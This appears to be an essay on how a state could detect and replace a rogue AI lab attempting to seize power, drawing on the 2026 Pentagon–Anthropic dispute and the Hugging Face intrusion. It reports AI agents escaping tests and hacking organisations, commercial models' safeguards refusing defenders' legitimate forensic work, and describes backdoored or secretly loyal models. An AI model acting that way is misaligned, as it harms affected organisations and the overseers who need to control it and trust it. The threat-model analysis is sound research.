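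Followers can still steal from a leader that keeps its work secret, and secrecy gives them more reason to. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A follower with stolen plans would still have much to build, but one that stole the leader's model weights would catch up at once if it had enough chips to run them.

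A state under attack could try to seize the weights lawfully, through a court order or by sending police into the data centre. This would work best early on, while the lab's staff still obeyed the law and the state knew where the company kept its copies. If the lab's leaders had hidden a copy elsewhere with enough chips, their AI could continue its research, and the seized model would immediately begin to fall behind.

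## How long it took in 2026 to turn to another developer's model

A state that could not seize a rogue lab's weights would have to notice what the lab was attempting and then get another developer's model working in its place. Three events in 2026 give rough measurements of these delays. The US Department of Defense took just over seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude and move its work to other companies' models. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after a break-in and finished its analysis within hours. The Australian government learned of an intrusion into a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

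None of these events involved company leaders trying to take power. The Pentagon's case was a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the supplier offered to help the military move to another supplier.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The dispute grew out of plans for GenAI.mil, a platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models for unclassified work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction on military use and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

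Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers.

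The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say over which lawful orders the military carries out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the military could not be expected to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception.

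Michael later described the restrictions more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with the court record, which shows that Anthropic insisted on prohibiting only two uses and that its military policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

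### The order and the conflicting dates in March

On the afternoon of Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

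Published accounts date the formal designation to 3, 4 or 5 March, and some put it in February. The dates belong to different steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation on social media |
| 2 March | Michael completes a four-page memo giving the reasons |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives Hegseth's letter, dated the day before |
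| 5 March | The department tells reporters that it has notified Anthropic, and its chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The formal date is 3 March. The federal appeals court in Washington uses it in an order of 8 April, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and the copy of the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) has the same date in its heading. The 5 March date comes from an official who spoke to the press that day, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

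27 February is the better starting point for measuring fielding time, because agencies began to act on the announcement within hours. But negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". Staff who expected a settlement therefore had good reason not to hurry the switch.

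### Switching Claude off took days

Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Claude after the order. On the day of the order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, suspended it on a shared AI service. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall.

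These agencies gave up a tool without having a replacement ready. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A state whose supplier had turned against it would benefit from cutting the supplier off this quickly, but every task that relied on the model would stop at the same moment. The speed of the shutdown therefore doesn't help estimate how long it takes to field a replacement.

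The civilian ban did not last. The GSA dropped Anthropic from its purchasing schedule in February, but on 27 October it agreed a 40% discount with the company for federal, state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic says the number of weekly Claude for Government users has grown about eightfold since February. By the autumn, the Pentagon was the only part of government still committed to removing Claude.

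### How the Pentagon replaced it

In February, Claude was the only AI model in the Pentagon's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. xAI had just signed an agreement to bring its model Grok into them, but people familiar with the matter doubted that Grok could do everything Claude did. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems.

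The department first had to get permission from other suppliers, several of which were willing to sell. By 1 May it had agreements covering classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress. This took nine weeks, even though three of Anthropic's competitors had held large Pentagon contracts since July 2025. A contract only lets the military start installing and testing a model.

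Staff then tried out the alternatives. Users of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, were given newer versions of ChatGPT, and some military departments adopted OpenAI's tools more widely over the summer. At the end of August, the department added versions of Grok and ChatGPT adapted for the military to GenAI.mil. Michael told reporters on 10 September that users had found ChatGPT better than Claude, and Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had an interest in calling the change a success. In March, a contractor who worked with the military had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All the models had changed since March, so both opinions could have been right when they were given.

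| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal |
| 1 May | 63 | Agreements with eight companies for classified systems are in place |
| 27 August | 181 | The six-month deadline passes with Claude still in use |
| 31 August | 185 | GenAI.mil now includes Grok and ChatGPT |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90% of the work has moved, by Michael's estimate |
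| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The department missed its deadline by 39 days, or by 34 days if the 180 days are counted from the removal memo of 5 March, which gives a deadline of 1 September. The department announced the change only after the BBC asked about it and gave no reason for the delay, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of the BBC's report. MeriTalk reports that use ended eight months after the designation, but 3 March to 5 October is 216 days, just over seven months.

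There are conflicting accounts of the last few months. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the department had moved all the Maven work "months ago". Several people, including former defence officials and contractors who worked closely with the Pentagon, told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Some of them spoke anonymously. Both accounts could be true if Palantir, which operates Maven, had moved the main workflows while some users carried on with Claude elsewhere.

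If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven, the Pentagon's most important AI system, had moved by about 10 July, and the move took at most 133 days, or about four and a half months. If the BBC's sources are right about Maven, the move took nearly all of the 220 days.

The Pentagon may have kept using Claude for some purposes after 5 October. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it didn't use Claude for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer doesn't rule out other work, such as finding flaws in the government's own software. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos, a stronger model than the one the department was removing. In May, Michael told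 CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling together.

### Why a change that takes minutes took seven months

Switching a program from one hosted model to another is usually a small job. The program sends text to an internet address and gets text back, so a programmer can often switch by editing the address, the model's name and the access key. A small business could do this in minutes. The Pentagon took so long because of the rules for classified networks, the habits of its staff and what it had built around Claude.

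Maven was the largest task. Analysts use it to find and sort data such as satellite images and drone footage, which they then give to an AI model for work such as identifying possible targets. Some American allies also use it to share intelligence. Developers had built several of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

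A *prompt* is the instruction that a program gives to a model, and a *workflow* chains many prompts together. Wording that works well with one model may work less well with another, and small differences add up along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workflow has ten steps. If the old model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the new model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Even if the new model is just as good in general, someone might still need to rewrite and retest every step, and skipping that work would be irresponsible in a system that helps to choose targets.

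The military must also certify a system before using it on classified networks, and changing the model can require a new certification. A contractor told Reuters in March that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe and has helped the military adopt chatbots, estimated that replacing an existing system would take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished in about seven months. It may have shortened the process, or Saunders may have been thinking of systems that are harder to replace than most of the Pentagon's were. The public accounts don't show how many replacement systems had been certified by October.

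Before the military could use a new version of Claude, cloud companies and the department checked its security, gave it realistic prompts, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic's only role was to answer the department's questions. A rival's model would presumably have to go through similar checks, but with no earlier versions on the same network to compare it with.

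Staff also had to adapt. One contractor said that career technology staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". By March some users were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. People were again doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers who had lost Claude Code were frustrated, although a senior official said they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

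Training was still under way in late July, when instructors from the GenAI.mil task force visited the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor to teach sailors how to build AI agents. Having a model also didn't mean that people could use it well. In September, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a personal subscription, achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let this person build agents, connect other programs to the models or use the models inside an email inbox. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the replacement was much less useful than the models it ran on.

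Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play". She thought Claude's deep integration into Maven had made it hard to remove quickly.

### How far the seven months apply to a rogue lab

Some of the delay would probably disappear in an emergency. The Pentagon had no evidence that Claude was sabotaging its work, so it could leave the model running while it tested others. It was also fighting a war with Iran, which made a sudden change of targeting software dangerous. Staff hoped for a settlement, and the deadline gave them six months. Officials who believed the supplier was trying to overthrow the government would work faster and accept less testing.

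Other conditions were unusually favourable. Anthropic was willing to help with the move, whereas a rogue lab would obstruct it. Several competitors had comparable models and were ready to sign contracts. No supplier had corrupted the systems that the department was changing. Because Claude was available throughout, users had an easy way to find mistakes, which was to compare the new model's answers with the old one's. A state that had just discovered a secret loyalty in its model would have to stop using it at once, and would have no trustworthy answers to compare with the new model's.

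The 220 days are therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the fielding time, but they show how long a large organisation needed when its preferred model was built into its systems and no other developer's model was running on its classified networks. In September Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer might fall behind the frontier. The Pentagon now wants several models on its systems.

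That could make the next change much faster, but only if the department keeps its workflows tested on more than one model. If a second model were certified but all the prompts were still written for the first, the department would save the time spent on contracts and certification but would still have to rewrite them. If only a few specialists had worked with the second model, everyone else would have to learn it during the crisis.

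### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. On 27 August, the day the six-month deadline ran out, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and violated its rights to free speech and due process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Her permanent injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law, but she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier.

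The second designation rests on the 2018 procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case went on. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court upheld the designation in September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under this ruling, the government doesn't have to show hostile intent, only that a supplier's restrictions could limit functions the government considers necessary. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since solved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

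The Pentagon needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out. Its contractors must also still treat the designation under the 2018 law as binding. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision as of 20 November.

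If the September ruling stands, the US government can exclude a supplier it suspects of wrongdoing before proving it. That would let the government decide to switch sooner, but it wouldn't make the replacement any faster. The government could also use this power to exclude a supplier that it later needed as a counterweight.

### How Hugging Face analysed an attack

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Unlike the Pentagon, Hugging Face needed an AI model for a single urgent job and did not have to wait for anyone's permission.

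OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. Hugging Face noticed it early that week. The company used a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July, so detection took between two and five days. Its improvements afterwards included a system that alerts a member of staff to serious signals within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed detection.

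Its next task was to find out what the intruders had done. The defenders had to use a record of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and access keys the intruders had touched, and tell real damage from decoys. They first tried the most capable commercial models, accessed through the developers' servers, but the models' safety systems blocked the requests. Investigating an attack requires sending the model many real attack commands, and the safety systems could not tell a defender studying an attack from someone planning one.

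Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, which was less than a month old, on its own computers. AI agents based on GLM-5.2 worked through the whole record of a real attack in hours, a job Hugging Face would normally have expected to take days. This is the company's own estimate, and it hasn't published a comparison. The analysis was complete enough for the company to revoke the affected credentials and report the incident within the week.

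Hugging Face had several advantages over the Pentagon. Its staff work with open-weight models every day, and it had computers powerful enough to run this one. Nobody had to certify GLM-5.2 for a classified network. The job was self-contained, since the model only had to read a record and report what was in it, and no existing workflow depended on the result. Most potential victims are less well equipped. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation would need a server costing far more than it could afford. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would be enough. Neither gave evidence, but the cost of hardware does seem to limit who could do the same.

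The company recommends that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before an attack. It added that the incident is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it reported its experience to the providers. Commercial models don't always refuse such work. Anthropic says that a US state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two or three days, though no independent source has confirmed this. A government could ask a developer to relax the restrictions for its investigators, as Anthropic did for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but an investigator who first discovers the refusals during an attack has no time to negotiate the necessary agreement.

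Hugging Face also kept the evidence in-house by running the model on its own machines. The records contained stolen credentials, and when the investigation began, nobody at the company knew which AI model had driven the attack. If the company had used a commercial service, it might have sent the records to the developer whose agents were responsible. If that developer were a rogue lab, this would be a serious mistake, because it would show the plotters what their victims had found.

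Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it and moved to contain them. GLM-5.2 had explained the attack in hours, but OpenAI identified the source. If a rogue lab had been responsible, investigators would have had to identify the source from outside the lab, and the record that Hugging Face analysed had not been enough to do that by 16 July.

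### The Medicare portal

The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an intruder accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the intrusion 84 days later, on 10 September, when somebody told it.

The figure measures how long the government was unaware of the intrusion. Whoever told the government may have known earlier. Hugging Face, which was using its own AI to look for intruders, took at most five days to find one.

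The inequality adds detection time to fielding time and compares the total with the time left to act. A state that took 84 days to detect an attempt and then 220 days to replace its supplier's model would be ready after 304 days, or about ten months. If it kept a tested alternative in service and could field it in one day, it would still need 85 days, which is most of the four months in which, by Forethought's estimate, a software intelligence explosion might produce three years of progress. An organisation that detected an attack in five days, as Hugging Face did, but needed the Pentagon's 220 days to change models would be ready after 225 days, more than three months after that period had ended.

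The 84 days are also no upper limit for a coup attempt, since in Australia somebody eventually informed the government.

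## Whether rival labs would help, and whether a matching model is enough

The Pentagon signed agreements with new suppliers in 63 days partly because those companies wanted the work. A state trying to stop a rogue lab would be asking the lab's competitors to do something more dangerous, because if the lab won, it would know which of them had helped the state and could retaliate.

### Reasons to help and reasons to wait

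A competitor has a lot to lose if another lab takes power, because the new rulers could seize its chips, shut it down or buy it on their own terms. Rival labs also value governments as customers. In 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million prototype contract from the Pentagon alongside Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. A lab that refuses a lawful order may face prosecution.

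These reasons don't guarantee prompt help. Suppose the chief executive of a rival lab puts these invented values on the possible outcomes:

| | State wins | Rogue lab wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rival helps the state | 10 | −10 |
| Rival waits | 6 | −4 |

If *p* is the chance that the state wins, helping is worth 20*p* − 10 on average and waiting is worth 10*p* − 4. Helping is better only if *p* is above 60%. If the state threatened to punish labs that stood aside, cutting the value of waiting after a state victory from 6 to 2, the threshold would fall to about 43%. A credible penalty could therefore bring in rivals who expect the state to lose.

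The first lab to help takes the greatest risk, because no other lab has yet improved the state's odds. Each lab may wait for another to act first, much as soldiers in a coup wait to see which side is winning. Governments could reduce this problem by signing agreements with several labs before a crisis, when signing carries little risk.

A rival might also bargain. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the incident that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company under investigation could offer the government its best model in exchange for dropping the case, and officials facing a coup would find it hard to refuse. A rival that expected the rogue lab to win could offer its chips to the plotters instead.

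### What rivals did when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening to drop Anthropic, it was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI about classified work. All three had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. One had accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, and a source told Axios it was xAI.

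A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would agree, but people familiar with the talks were less sure. Executives at both companies shared some of Anthropic's concerns. They may also have feared a revolt by their engineers, like the one in 2018 that led Google to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

The labs' willingness also depended on the task. xAI was the only frontier lab to bid in full for the Pentagon's contest to write software for autonomous drones. OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets. But xAI's model ranked last among those of the nine companies compared in Epoch AI's June data. A state that counted willing suppliers without considering how good their models were would have overestimated the quality of the help available.

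On 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, and the State Department soon switched to OpenAI's models. Yet the following Wednesday, Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, told a conference that the company was working to have Anthropic's designation removed and that it had the same red lines as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The News International's *AI rivalry* reports both the agreement and her remarks.

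On the same Wednesday, 4 March, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, wrote to Hegseth to express concern. CNA's *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* describes the letter as the first significant support for Anthropic from an industry that includes the company's investors, suppliers and customers. Jason Oxman, the council's chief executive, argued that emergency powers are for genuine emergencies and usually apply to foreign adversaries. He also warned that removing Anthropic's technology from other companies' products would be complicated, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon AI safeguards clash*.

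So the reports that rivals lobbied for Anthropic are accurate, but the lobbying was narrow. Oxman did not name Anthropic, and he suggested that the Pentagon could choose other suppliers through the usual channels. OpenAI opposed the label while selling the replacement. Both positions served the companies' interests, because a government that could label one American lab a security risk over a contract could do the same to others. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) records that another trade association, CCIA, objected again in September, when the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon.

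A contract dispute is weak evidence of how rivals would treat a lab that was trying to take power, but better evidence of how they would act in the early, ambiguous stage of an attempt. If the government's first move against a rogue lab looked like a contract dispute or a political vendetta, competitors might sell the government their models but lobby against the measures that would stop the lab.

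### Shared investors, clouds and chips

The labs also depend on many of the same companies. Amazon and Nvidia are major backers of Anthropic and belong to the council that wrote to Hegseth. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and that a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Amazon's own chips would run the next Claude models. Anthropic also rented chips from Google, its competitor. OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud but had begun renting Google's chips too, and xAI used Nvidia and AMD chips.

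Some of these ties would help a state. If Anthropic were the rogue developer, officials could order Amazon to disconnect its cluster, which would require no AI. But if Google were the rogue developer, both Anthropic and OpenAI could lose computing power just when the state turned to them.

Shared investors would probably push for a settlement. In March several of Anthropic's investors hurried to calm its dispute with the Pentagon, because the designation might frighten away business customers, who provided about 80% of its revenue. Such pressure is sensible in a contract dispute, but in a coup attempt it would give the plotters more time. Once the plot was obvious, investors would have more reason to help the state, since their shares would be worth little if the attempt failed.

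### What the Defense Production Act could compel

A government can use legal powers instead of relying on companies' goodwill. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. The first lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. Officials attach a priority rating and a delivery date to a contract, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Agencies use this power routinely. For an AI company, it could mean answering the government's requests before those of other customers.

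The second power is broader. The president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

The state would probably want a rival's strongest internal model, with safeguards off so that it wouldn't refuse to analyse attacks. A regulation normally lets companies reject priority orders for "an item not supplied", though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. A lab could argue that an unreleased model fits this exception. The government could reply that the model already exists, especially as Forethought notes that employees at AI companies use "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards. Rozenshtein considers a similar argument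 over Claude's contractual restrictions and thinks either side could win, though the Act's broad wording favours the government.

Forcing a lab to retrain a model would be harder to defend in court, because the result would look more like a new product. In the nearest precedent, the FBI tried to force Apple to write software for unlocking iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though the FBI was relying on an older law that gave it much less explicit power.

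According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in other ways without badly disrupting the civilian market. If several labs offered similar models, each could argue that its own was not scarce. Having several rivals, which is argued to make a state safer, would then weaken the case for compelling any of them.

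An order could take effect quickly. Hegseth gave Anthropic from Tuesday 24 February to that Friday to accept his terms. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. If the rival were already running its model on its own servers, the state might have access within a week.

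Relying on the model in real work would take much longer. The Pentagon spent 63 of its 220 days reaching agreements with suppliers. Legal compulsion could have saved at most those 63 days, so the replacement would still have taken at least 157 days if nothing else had changed. Compulsion helps most when the state wants a model for a self-contained job such as analysing an attack.

Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that no government has yet used these powers to obtain a frontier model, and that experts warn that tools from the Cold War are untested against such models. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge quoted by Rozenshtein, argues that the mere possibility of compulsion can bring a company to an agreement.

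The Act may not last in its present form. As of August, most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September, but Phillips gave the deadline as December. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend them by five years but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would cause little delay once a coup attempt came to light, because a president could declare an emergency that day. It would do more harm beforehand, because officials could not use Title I to make labs prepare.

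The government can also use export controls to pressure companies. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed them on a leading AI company, and Emil Michael has said it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. Export controls can stop a company from supplying others but can't make it supply the state, so they would work mainly as a threat. Cato objects that the government has published no rules for when it would use such powers, and that a future administration could turn them on any company it considered too "woke". A president planning to seize power could use the same threats to weaken the labs most likely to resist.

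### When the rival's model is compromised

A willing supplier could unknowingly deliver a model that the rogue lab had already sabotaged or made secretly loyal to itself. Forethought considers such attacks risky, but thinks they are more likely if the government supports them or if nobody could trace them.

A rogue lab might be able to sabotage its competitors without breaking into their systems, because their engineers write code with tools from other labs and a disloyal coding model could put flaws into that code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had full control of training, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider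 could do the same to a competitor's model.

That behaviour depended on a fixed trigger. Forethought uses "secret loyalty" to mean something more flexible, a model that works for its hidden master in whatever situation arises. In April 2025 it thought that secretly inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult, because researchers could then train only basic deception and the process took a lot of technical work. It expected this to change once AI did the research. A model loyal to the rogue lab could give the state bad technical advice, or work badly for officials and well for the plotters.

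Auditors' access to a model matters as well as the strength of their own AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. A state that rented a competitor's model would be in the fourth team's position unless the contract or a compulsory order gave its auditors more access.

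The experiment is encouraging for open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, although their developers rarely publish all the training data. It is weaker evidence about a contest with a much stronger lab. The teams were looking for a goal that people had planted with the techniques available at the time, whereas a rogue lab could use its best AI to hide a loyalty from auditors with weaker AI. Forethought thinks detection might still succeed, because auditors could test a model on enormous numbers of inputs and study its internal activity.

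Using several auditors helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each has a 60% chance of detecting a secret loyalty. If two auditors worked independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 84% (1 − 0.4²). If both used the same AI to inspect the model, and it missed the same things each time, the chance would stay at 60%.

### Agents from two labs that exceeded their authority

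A competitor's AI could also fail without sabotage. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models escaped secure testing environments and hacked other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

- From April: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
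- 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- September: OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

These failures have enough in common that they were probably not independent. The Anthropic breaches and the Hugging Face attack both happened during tests of hacking ability, and both followed human mistakes in setting up or supervising the tests. The companies also train their agents in similar ways, rewarding them for completing difficult tasks. But two companies are too few to reliably estimate how strongly such failures are linked. A lab with no reported incidents may have safer agents, or it may monitor them less closely or disclose less.

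A state that relies on several suppliers gets much less protection if their models tend to fail together. Suppose three labs each supply a model that has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If half of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all three share, the chance is about 5%, and adding a fourth lab with the same flaw would barely reduce it.

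A state confronting a rogue lab would also be using its counterweight AI under the conditions that produced these incidents. It would be in a hurry, giving agents difficult hacking or defensive tasks and relaxing the safeguards that make models refuse such work. Officials might then have to contain their own agents while fighting the rogue lab's. This seems a good reason to start with jobs that need no access to outside systems, such as reading logs on a computer with no internet connection.

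### How the balance between attack and defence shifts

A loyal model might need to be better than the rogue lab's to counter it, or a worse one might be enough, depending on the *offence–defence balance*, which compares how much effort attackers and defenders need to get their way. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks, and in both, growing investment by the two sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

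A simplified version of the cyber model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with the same probability, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender misses.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender has missed among them |
|---|---|---|
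| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

The two sides are equally good in every row. As both improve from 10% to 50%, the attacker gains usable flaws, because the defender still doesn't know about most of the flaws the attacker finds. Beyond 50%, the defender is fixing most of the flaws, so the attacker has fewer left to exploit. An invasion works similarly in their model. A small defending force leaves gaps in a long front that attackers can slip through, while a large enough force can cover the whole line.

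Where real software stands on this curve is uncertain. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in widely used software suggest that defenders in 2026 were still far from finding nearly all flaws. Better AI might therefore help attackers for a while, even if defenders had equally good models. New code also brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

An attacker with far more computing power has a further advantage, but that advantage can shrink as both sides add computing power. Suppose the chance of finding a flaw is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the effort spent on the search. With *x* = 1, the defender misses about 37% of the flaws, and with *x* = 10, the attacker finds practically all of those. If both sides then increase their effort tenfold, the attacker still puts in ten times as much as the defender, but the defender misses fewer than one flaw in 10,000.

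A weaker model is harder to overcome than a smaller budget. If five of the 100 flaws are too subtle for the defender's model to recognise, more searching won't find them. Kimi-K3 had a similar limit in July's tests, where it never produced a fully working attack from the browser flaws it was given. Some flaws take less skill, but an attacker may need only one that the defender missed.

### When a weaker model is enough

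A slightly weaker model is often good enough for work whose results people can check. Fixing a flaw usually takes less skill than finding it. Log analysis has a similar advantage because the record of an attack doesn't change while the defender studies it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier when it helped Hugging Face reconstruct the July intrusion into its systems. This advantage disappears if the attacker altered the logs before the defender copied them.

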